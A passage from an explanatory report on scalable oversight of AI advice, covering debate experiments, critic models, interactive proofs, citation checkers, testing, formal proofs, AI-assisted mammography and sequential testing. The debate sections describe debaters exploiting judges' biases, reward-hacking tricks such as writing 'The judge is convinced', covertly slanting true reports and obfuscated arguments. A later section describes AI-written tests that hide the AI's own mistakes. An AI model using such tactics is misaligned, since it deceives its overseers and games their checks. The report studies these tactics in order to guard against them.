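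| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points after a debate. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, which is worse for an overseer than learning nothing. However, the two groups' final scores differ by only nine points. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, so chance could easily explain that difference. The evidence that debate helps people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy.

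A judge's confidence after a debate was a useful signal of whether the judge was right. Of the judges who read a debate, with or without a group discussion afterward, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who reported at least 75% confidence.

In the weighted vote, the researchers combined several people's choices and gave more weight to the more confident ones. An unweighted vote reached 62.5% accuracy. When people discussed the debate before answering again, accuracy stayed at about 62%, so an overseer with several colleagues could simply collect their votes.

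AI judges started out more accurate than people, probably because their training data included many of the facts, and debate did not reliably improve their accuracy. Discussion among copies of one model was risky. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with a wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, such judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, perhaps because the models' errors were less correlated.

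These results fall well short of what the hospital needs. If judges with 57.6% accuracy did equally well on true and false statements, their detection rate would be 57.6% and their false-alarm rate 42.4%. That ratio of 1.36 is below the 1.57 the manager needs, so a debate that left her no more accurate than these judges would be worth nothing. If she matched the weighted vote's 65.3% accuracy, the debate would be worth about $6,500. But the judges were laypeople reading short texts about unfamiliar subjects, and a systems manager judging claims about her own computers should do better.

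### One good critique may be enough

In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned each AI an answer to defend. The consultant therefore had to argue for a wrong answer half the time, even when it could have given the right one. This makes consultancy look worse than it is in practice, because a hospital's AI normally defends the answer it reached itself.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their "open consultancy", an AI solves a problem and argues for its solution. In their debate, a critic also reads the solution and says whether it agrees, and then both argue to a weaker AI judge. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual reasoning puzzles, so the researchers could establish the right answers.

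They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Change in score from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

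The last two changes could be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For the hospital's manager, a 10-point rise in the detection rate with no extra false alarms would be worth $6,000.

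Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that did not benefit. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test the first condition on past cases before using debates.

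Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. A hospital could therefore ask a second model for a single critique of the first model's advice and skip the rebuttals.

Rebuttals may matter more when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model, Alice, learned to persuade an AI judge while another, Bob, criticised Alice's answers. A weakened judge that also saw Alice's reply to Bob was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it.

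If the overseer is worried only about honest mistakes, she may not need AIs to argue against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AIs that disagreed on expert-level questions work together to find the exact point in dispute, and either AI could change its mind. Judges then chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% after a standard debate. However, the researchers assume that the AIs are not dishonest, and they expect both methods to be vulnerable if one is. Two cooperating AIs may also agree on a wrong answer, which the judge will probably accept.

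### How debaters mislead judges

A debater can win by exploiting the judge's cognitive biases, such as the tendency to find longer answers more convincing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's arguments exploited such a bias. Among judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, 63% chose that side, compared with two of the eight who did. The difference is encouraging, but eight judges are too few to be sure it is real.

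Warning judges about bias may not help much. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to a bias, and the judges who wrote them were as likely to side with the biased debater as those who noticed nothing. Judges who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning sided with the biased debater 47% of the time. The hospital's manager should probably check whether each step follows from the last and ignore how persuasive the whole argument feels.

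Training debaters to win makes this kind of judge hacking more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a debater trained without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and writing "The judge is convinced" in its own argument. Training with an opponent reduced this kind of cheating, but the opponent could also easily sway the judge, so adding one may replace one source of manipulation with another.

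A debate can mislead even when it ends with the right verdict and nobody says anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can still choose which true facts to present, how to frame them and in what order. For example, an AI might correctly persuade the manager that an update is safe while drawing all its examples of past crashes from a rival vendor's products. She makes the right decision today, but next year she may choose a supplier based on a skewed impression.

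Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a debater can pass on information about some other matter by slanting each report too slightly to affect its chance of winning, and that the total information grows with the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent look for a consistent slant across many rounds as well as for errors in single statements. This reduces the opportunity to slant reports, but it gives the judge more work and addresses only the kind of slant they studied. Keeping the debate short and on one question also limits how much a debater can convey.

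### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Judging a debate takes the overseer's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of it she needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the question's data and the transcript together, to be sure of the right answer whatever a dishonest debater does. (A bit is a single 0 or 1.)

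In cross-examination, one AI writes out every step of its reasoning and the other points to a single step that is wrong. Suppose Alice, the first AI, tells a hospital manager that an update needs 75 gigabytes and will fit in the 76 free on the server. The update's eight components need 9, 12, 7, 11, 8, 14, 6 and 10 gigabytes, and Alice writes out the running total as 21, 28, 37, 45, 59, 65 and 75. Bob, the second AI, points to the 37. The manager adds 28 and 11, gets 39 and rejects the claim without checking the other six sums. If Alice had added correctly, Bob would have had no wrong step to point to.

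When a calculation is longer, Alice has to write more, but the judge reads hardly any more. If every step is a simple logical operation on two bits, the judge reads Bob's pointer to a step and then three bits to check it. The judge reads 13 bits in total for a calculation with 1,024 steps and 23 for one with about a million.

The main result is that, for every question a debate of manageable length can settle, the number of bits the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The converse also holds, so a debate of manageable length can settle any question that a judge can settle with that few bits.

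These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that everyone agrees on what counts as a correct step, and that the judge never misreads one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models come close to this efficiency. Counting bits also understates the work for a person, who has to understand what the disputed step means.

### Questions that do not break into checkable parts

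Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by splitting a false claim into a great many plausible parts. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution that depends on how many errors the argument can withstand. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be unsound or fail to support the claim. Bob can check one of the papers she counts, chosen at random, and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. After ten independent picks, her chance of escaping is under 6%.

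If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and Bob would have to examine all 50. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Bob can win by showing that an argument is this fragile. Overseers could likewise refuse to rely on an argument that fails if any one of its many uncertain parts is wrong.

The number of attempts needed to catch a lie rises quickly when the parts have parts of their own. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false part at each of three levels, he catches the lie only once in 64 attempts on average. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how the human judgments work.

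Some questions are hard because the individual pieces of evidence are difficult to combine. The manager might confirm three reports that the update runs smoothly at other hospitals and still be wrong to feel reassured, because those hospitals all use the same records system and hers uses a different one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate procedures have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. They focus on judging whether an advanced AI is safe, where people's judgment is systematically flawed and nobody can safely learn by trial and error. Debate would be a poor choice for that task even if every individual statement were easy to check.

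### Questioning one AI until the evidence is sufficient

An overseer with only one AI can still question it without trusting its answers. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Each round has two error rates: the chance that a false claim passes a check the overseer carries out correctly, and the chance that she carries out the check wrongly.

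Suppose the AI claims that an update is compatible with the hospital's computers, and that a faulty update would conflict with at least half of them. In each round the manager picks a computer at random, asks the AI to show that the vendor supports its hardware, and looks it up in the vendor's list. A correctly executed check misses a false claim at most 50% of the time. If she carries out 95% of checks correctly, and a false claim might pass all the others, it passes a round with a probability of at most

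1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.50) = 52.5%

The manager accepts the claim only if it passes every round, so the chance of accepting a false claim after n rounds is at most 0.525ⁿ. True claims can fail too, because the AI may cite the wrong entry or she may misread it. If the AI answers adequately 99% of the time, a true claim's chance of passing each round is at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%.

| Rounds | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Guaranteed value to the hospital |
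|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 94% | 22.9 |
| 3 | 14.5% | 83% | 35.5 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 74% | 32.8 |
| 8 | 0.6% | 61% | 23.2 |

(Values are in thousands of dollars, before the cost of the manager's time, and assume that incompatibility is the only kind of fault.)

Three rounds are better than eight here because, after the third, the additional false alarms outweigh the crashes that further questions would prevent.

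The guarantee requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. An answer that merely sounds reasonable does not count. The manager can still follow up on suspicions, as long as she mixes in enough random checks. If only half of her checks are random, and the others might catch nothing, she should treat each round as half as likely to expose a false claim as it would be if all her checks were random.

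Some claims are too hard to expose in this way. In the conference schedule with 50 requirements and one conflict, an organiser who draws requirements at random and never makes a mistake would need 149 draws to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, so it would be better to check all 50. The method also does not test for faults that none of the questions address. Zhang and colleagues have tested it only with a second AI in the human's role, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would carry out the checks.

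### When to buy a debate instead of a second opinion

A plain second opinion requires no judgment from the overseer, only a record of how often the second model catches the first one's mistakes. It is the better choice when she couldn't follow the arguments in a debate, or when the question depends on an overall impression that can't be broken into parts. A debate is worth the extra effort when the critic is likely to see something she would miss and she can check what it points to, ideally with a quick test. It is also more useful when she suspects the adviser of leaving things out.

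The manager does not have to choose in advance. Suppose the second model reviews 1,000 updates that the first AI called safe, and flags 24 of the 60 faulty ones and 94 of the 940 sound ones. If she delays every flagged update, the 94 needless delays cost $9.4 million. She could instead have the two models debate each of the 118 flagged updates. If the debates let her dismiss half of the false alarms, they would save $4.7 million, or almost $40,000 per debate.

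That saving depends on her dismissing only the wrong objections. If the first AI also persuaded her to dismiss five of the 24 correct ones, the resulting crashes would cost $5 million, and she would have done better to delay all 118 updates without hearing the arguments.

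## Evidence from outside AI, from sources and tests to human experts

Two models in a debate can overlook the same fault because they read the same release notes and learned from similar data. A library catalogue, a test machine or a biopsy produces its result differently, so it is less likely to be wrong on the same cases as the AI. These checks often cost more than a second model, and each settles a narrower question than the overseer wants answered.

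| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source checking | The cited document exists | Whether it supports the claim | People's time spent on flags |
| Test | The advice worked in the conditions tried | All other conditions | Realistic conditions and known right answers |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement says what the overseer meant | Writing and reading the statement |
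| Human expert | A trained person agrees | Mistakes that experts share with each other or pick up from the AI | Expert hours |
| New data | A fact that no judge had before | How much that fact bears on the decision | Collecting it and waiting for it |

### Checking whether cited sources exist

GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, examined the 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found invented citations in 53 of them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools meant to catch such citations. Its benchmark has 2,526 references, some genuine and the rest containing one of 14 kinds of error, such as a made-up identifier or a title that differs from the real one by a word or two.

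| Tool | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 references | Share of flags that are right if 2% of references are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | about $0 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | $3.30 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | $5.00 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 | 4.0% |
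| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | $0.25 | 2.6% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | about $0 | 24.8% |

The costs are estimates, and Gemini's is a minimum. The last tool, bibtex-updater, is the researchers' own program and uses fixed rules to compare each reference with several databases. They developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its scores as an upper bound.

The last column is low for every tool because bad references are rare. Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references and 20 of them are bad, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic. Claude Opus 4.7 flags 18 of the 20 bad references and 151 (15.4%) of the 980 genuine ones, so only 18 of its 169 flags, or about 11%, are right.

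Running the model costs about $5. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all adds 14 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise only about 59 flags, which would take about five hours to check, but it would miss half of the bad references. Newer models will probably do better, but if 2% of references are bad, even a tool that caught every bad one would need a false-alarm rate of about 2% for half of its flags to be right.

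The same tool is far more useful where bad references are common. If 30% of references were bad, about 72% of Opus's flags would be right. In the tests on Colombian law, about half of the legal norms that models cited were wrong. At that rate, about 85% of the flags from a checker with Opus's error rates would be right.

Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its detection rate, but it still flagged nearly half of the genuine references. It tended to flag a reference when one database had no record of it, even though no database covers everything. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues applied fixed rules to search results from three databases. Flagging every reference missing from any of the three gave a false-alarm rate of 73%. Flagging only those missing from all three cut that rate to 5%, but it also cut the detection rate from 84% to 25%, because many bad references give the title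 of a real paper with the wrong authors or venue. A good checker therefore has to compare authors and venues too.

A model that checks references from memory is hardly an outside check. On papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose to 76%. Rewording the instructions alone could also change a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so an overseer should measure the rate for her own set-up.

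Most of the benchmark's errors are artificial, but Kim and colleagues also tried the tools on 341 references that ChatGPT had produced. Their own program caught all the invented papers but only 3 of the 12 real papers cited with the wrong authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the bad references from GPT-3.5 and 58% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer papers and made subtler mistakes about real ones. As AI advisers improve, simple lookups may catch a smaller share of their bad citations.

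None of these tools reads the cited document. The three trade publications in the magnet case would have passed every one of them, even though all three relied on the same press release.

### Running the code or the system

A test can reveal an error that every reader of the code has overlooked, because it shows what the code does. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a programming task they had done with an AI in or before the summer of 2025. About 53% wrote that they had judged the result by running the code, 23% by inspecting its output and 19% by reading the code. Only 2.8% mentioned a test suite (a set of prepared checks with known right answers), 2% had asked a colleague, and two people had asked another AI. Some may have done more than they wrote down.

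Their confidence in their own judgment was not reliably related to the checks they described, but it was higher among people who trusted the AI or themselves more. An overseer who asks a colleague whether the code works should therefore ask what he ran and what a wrong result would have looked like.

Suppose an AI writes a script that combines a hospital's patient list with its laboratory results. The script runs without an error and draws a believable chart, but it has dropped 40 of the 1,000 patients because their identification numbers begin with a zero. Running the script again wouldn't reveal the missing patients, but someone could discover the problem in a minute by counting the patients before and after the lists are combined.

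Often nobody knows the right answer in advance. O'Brien and colleagues point out that scientists write code to explore data, or to simulate systems they cannot observe directly. They can still run the code on invented data whose answer they chose, or compare its output with an earlier result, as 7.5% of these researchers did. Producing such answers usually takes most of the effort in testing, since running the tests takes very little.

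Passing a test is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If a program handles 300 randomly chosen cases without error, the overseer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such cases. In a hospital with 10,000 cases a month, that still allows almost 100 monthly failures. This bound applies only to cases like those tested. For example, a full test of an update on a copy of the hospital's system may reveal little about how the update performs when 2,000 staff log in at eight in the morning.

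The tests can also contain the AI's own mistake. If the AI treated the identification numbers as ordinary whole numbers in the script, it will probably use ordinary whole numbers in the tests too, and the script will pass. Someone else should supply at least some of the test cases. The AI shouldn't see those cases beforehand, or it could write code that handles them and little else.

### Proofs that a computer checks

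A proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The author writes a precise statement and then the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the overseer has to read the statement but not the proof, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines and comes from an AI she distrusts.

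Suppose an AI writes a program to sort invoices by date, with a Lean proof that the output is always in date order. The same theorem would hold for a program that deleted every invoice, because an empty list is in order. The theorem should also have required the output to contain the same invoices as the input. Checking the proof would not have exposed this omission, and if the AI also wrote the theorem statement, a person has to look for it.

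Assumptions need the same attention, because any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which shows whether the author left a gap or added a convenient axiom.

Engineers divide the work in the same way when they use KeYmaera X, a proof checker for software that controls physical systems such as train brakes. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected it to OpenAI's GPT-5. The model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X runs it and reports where it fails, and the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. This proved all five test problems, each within eight runs and $24 of model use. KeYmaera X's existing automatic methods could prove none of them. One of the problems, about the coolant in a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three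 days.

In another of the problems, a forest department must keep the numbers of predators and prey above fixed minimums forever, although it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. In the 49-line proof, the department adds just enough animals to bring the two populations to a balance at which neither changes. A forester needs to read only the statement, not the proof. The statement assumes that the populations follow a standard pair of equations and that the department can add any quantity of animals, including fractions of an animal. If the department can add only whole animals, it might never reach the exact balance on which the proof depends.

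Once the formal statement matches the claim, a proof checker has an almost perfect detection rate, but it can raise many false alarms, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false. When Kabra and colleagues gave GPT-5 a full list of its earlier attempts instead of the summary, it proved only two of the five claims, though all five were true. The larger limitation is that few decisions can be written as a formal statement. For example, nobody can prove that a trade ministry will renew a licence.

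### One human reader or two

For most decisions, the outside check is a person. In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI could decide which scans needed the second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and almost all the others went to one. The program also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring scans. The radiologists made every decision about whether to recall a woman for further examination.

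*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

| | AI support | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
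| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group had a score of 10, so the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, saving about 0.92 of a reading per woman. On reading time alone, the program is worth buying if it costs less per woman than the readings it saves.

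The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which indicates how many cancers screening misses. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI support was at most 20% worse than double reading. They did not show that it reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cases.

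The higher detection rate is better evidence of an improvement, since chance would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.031). However, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early tumour, which suggests that harmless cancers do not account for most of the difference.

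The trial doesn't show that a second reader adds nothing for scans with lower scores, because it compared one radiologist who had the AI program's help with two who didn't. The results come from one country, one AI program and one make of machine, and outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* add that nobody has yet evaluated whether the method is cost-effective.

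The radiologists also saw the risk score while they read the scans. The researchers showed it to them hoping that a low score would discourage false alarms and a high score would discourage them from dismissing a cancer. An overseer who wants a person to catch the AI's mistakes has a reason to hide the score, because a reader who sees "low risk" may look less carefully at a scan that the AI wrongly scored low. These radiologists did often overrule the program. Their instructions were to recall every woman whose scan was among the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled 39% of these women.

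### How many human labels an AI judge can save

An overseer also needs experts to mark a sample of her AI's past answers, so that she can find out how often it is wrong. She could have a second AI do most of the marking and use the experts only to correct its bias. Suppose the second AI marks 10,000 answers and passes 88% of them. Experts mark 500 other answers that it has also marked, and find that its pass rate on those is three percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is that 85% of the answers are right.

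Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this saves less than one might hope. If the judge is no more accurate than the AI it judges, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half, however many answers the judge marks. The most that a judge can do is to make each expert label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth. They show that ρ² can't exceed one half for such a judge, which limits the result to 2.

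The base rate again explains this. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong, and a judge correctly marks 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge rejects 90 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is about 0.39, and an overseer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs about 610.

In experiments on two common benchmarks, the best possible saving was less than half, and often far less, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful either. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the experts 95% of the time without helping the overseer find the wrong answers.

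The limit doesn't apply when an answer is much easier to judge than to produce, as when a test or a proof checker can judge it. Dorner and colleagues also note that their result applies to human judges. If an AI becomes more accurate than the people who mark its work, their marks need correcting too, and the overseer has to get the correct answers from another source. The Swedish trial used tissue samples and the cancer registry.

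Their theorem is about measuring an AI's average accuracy. A judge that saves few labels for that purpose can still be an excellent check on a single decision. The hospital's AI is right about 94% of the updates it calls safe. A second model that caught 90% of the faults the AI missed and wrongly flagged 10% of sound updates would be less accurate than the AI, but its review would still be worth $44,600 to the manager.

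### When every judge has read the same record

In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who had developed interval cancers. The radiologists still saw no sign of cancer in 82 of the women (69%), so another human reader at the original screening could hardly have helped those women.

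A better AI may not help much either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. Only about a tenth of all scans get this score, so the images do hold some information that radiologists miss, but the newer version extracted no more of it than the older one.

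In such cases an overseer should consider getting a new observation. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial of this approach. Among women whose mammograms looked clear to the radiologists, the researchers used an AI to pick out the 6.9% with the highest scores, then randomly chose which of those who agreed to take part would get an MRI. MRI is too expensive, and trained staff too scarce, to offer it to everyone.

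The hospital's manager is in the same position if the AI, the second model and her own engineers have all read the vendor's release notes. Suppose the notes contain a clue to only 30% of the faults that the AI misses. Rereading them can catch no more than that 30%, however many people and models do it, so it is worth at most $18,000. Another hospital with the same records system installed the update last night. If its report would reveal 60% of the faults that the AI misses and raise a false alarm for 5% of sound updates, the report is worth $31,300. Waiting a day for it costs $10,000, which leaves $21,300, still more than a perfect reading of the notes is worth.

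Rereading is the better choice when the record holds the answer and the AI overlooked it. The manager can find out how often that happens by checking the 12 faulty updates that her AI called safe. She could give an engineer the release notes for those 12, mixed with the notes for sound updates, and ask which ones look risky. The engineer shouldn't know which updates failed, because a person who knows about a crash can find a warning in almost any document. If he picks out nine of the 12 and few of the sound ones, a more careful reader would have caught most of the faults. If he picks out only two, she should spend the money on the telephone call to the other hospital instead.

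## Choosing the order of checks and when to stop

The hospital's manager now has three checks that each look worth buying. If the second AI model catches 80% of the faults that the first one misses, its review is worth $38,600. The report from the other hospital is worth $31,300 and the full test $55,100. These values add up to $125,000, more than twice the $60,000 that perfect information would be worth. The sum is too high because the three checks catch many of the same faults, and she can only avoid a crash once. So she has to consider the checks together, choosing their order and when to stop.

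### Recalculating after every result

In the basic procedure for a single decision, the manager works out the net value of each remaining check given the current chance of a fault, runs one check, updates that chance and repeats. She stops when no remaining check has a positive net value.

If she starts with the full test and it comes back clean, the chance of a fault falls from 6% to 0.3%. The second model's review, which had a net value of $37,600 before the test, is then worth nothing, because even a flag would raise the chance to only 2.5% and she would still install the update. If the test flags the update, the chance rises to 75%. Clean results from both the second model and the other hospital would lower it to 22%, still far above her 9.1% action threshold. Either way, she should stop after the test.

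These figures assume that the checks make independent errors. If the model tends to miss the same faults as the test, it adds even less after a clean result. Whatever the checks' error rates, perfect information is worth about $3,200 to the manager at a 0.3% chance of a fault, so no combination of further checks can be worth more than that.

### Screening with a model, then testing what it flags

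The full test has the highest net value of the three checks, $40,100, but it is cheaper to have the second model review every update first and run the full test only on the ones it flags.

Out of 1,000 updates, the model flags 48 of the 60 faulty ones and 94 of the 940 sound ones. Among the flagged updates, the chance of a fault is 34%, and the test has a net value of $33,000. Among the rest, the chance is 1.4%, just below the testing zone, and the test would cost $3,700 more than it is worth. The manager should therefore test the 142 flagged updates and install the other 858 without testing them.

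| Plan | Price of checks | Crashes | Needless delays | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install everything unchecked | 0 | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Review every update, delay the flagged ones | 1.0 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 22.4 |
| Test every update | 15.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 19.9 |
| Review every update, test the flagged ones | 3.1 | 14.4 | 0.2 | 17.7 |
| The same, if the model catches only 30% | 2.7 | 42.9 | 0.2 | 45.8 |

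(Amounts are in thousands of dollars per update.)

Screening has the highest value, at 17.7, although the model's review alone was worth less than the test alone. The review's standalone net value leaves out the option of following it with a test. When there are few checks, the manager can avoid undervaluing the review by comparing whole plans, as in the table.

Caution is needed because the model might catch only 30% of the missed faults, as in the last row, and 42 faulty updates in every 1,000 would then go in untested. The chance of a fault among the unflagged updates would be 4.7%, well inside the testing zone, so she would have to test those too and might as well skip the review.

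Screening beats testing everything only if the model catches at least 76% of the missed faults. The hospital can't establish that from its 12 past failures, because even if the model flagged all 12, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. Testing every update costs $2,200 more than screening if the model is good and saves $25,900 if it is poor, so the manager should probably keep testing everything until she has a longer record. Screening is more attractive if the test is slow, since 86% of updates would no longer have to wait for it.

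A flag alone can also justify a delay. If the model flagged only 2% of sound updates, the chance of a fault after a flag would be 72%. That is above the testing zone, so she should delay those updates without running the test.

### Wald's sequential test

The theory of when to stop collecting evidence goes back to the Second World War. The US Navy compared shell designs by firing a fixed number of rounds, perhaps a thousand. An officer objected that an experienced observer could often see after a few hundred that one design was clearly better or worse. In response, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a procedure for deciding when to stop, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

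The procedure keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Suppose several other hospitals installed the update last night and the manager can telephone them one at a time. As before, a hospital reports trouble in 60% of cases where the update is faulty and in 5% where it is sound. A report of trouble is 12 times as likely if the update is faulty, so it multiplies the score by 12. A clean report multiplies it by 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42.

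She also chooses how often she is willing to be wrong. If she accepts a 5% chance of delaying a sound update and a 5% chance of installing a faulty one, Wald's limits are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19. She delays the update as soon as the score passes 19, installs it as soon as the score falls below 1/19, and otherwise makes another call. She would delay after two reports of trouble in a row, or install after four clean ones in a row. One of each leaves the score at about 5, so she keeps calling.

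Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much this test saves compared with fixing the number of observations in advance. When both error rates are equal, the saving is between 36% and 75%. It is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%. Savings close to 75% require impractically low error rates, since even a 70% saving requires a rate of about 2 in 10 million.

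Overseers seldom want equal error rates, because one mistake is usually much worse than the other. Doerks and colleagues show that with unequal rates, the saving in observations can shrink to almost nothing for one of the two hypotheses. Moderate differences reduce the saving less. By their formulas, a manager who accepts a 10% chance of delaying a sound update but only a 1% chance of installing a faulty one needs 41% fewer observations when the update is sound and 66% fewer when it is faulty.

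Their results describe evidence that arrives continuously, and Wald's proof requires observations that are alike and independent. An overseer typically has one second model, one test and one expert, all different. Her checks may also not be independent, since hospitals that share a records system may all miss the same fault. The idea of two stopping points, with a region between them where continuing is worthwhile, still applies. But Wald's limits ignore the base rate and the losses, so an overseer should set her own at the probabilities where further evidence stops being worth gathering.

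### Checks that are useful only together

Most checks on AI advice partly overlap in what they reveal, as two readings of the same release notes do. When checks overlap, it is usually safe to stop once no remaining check is worth doing on its own.

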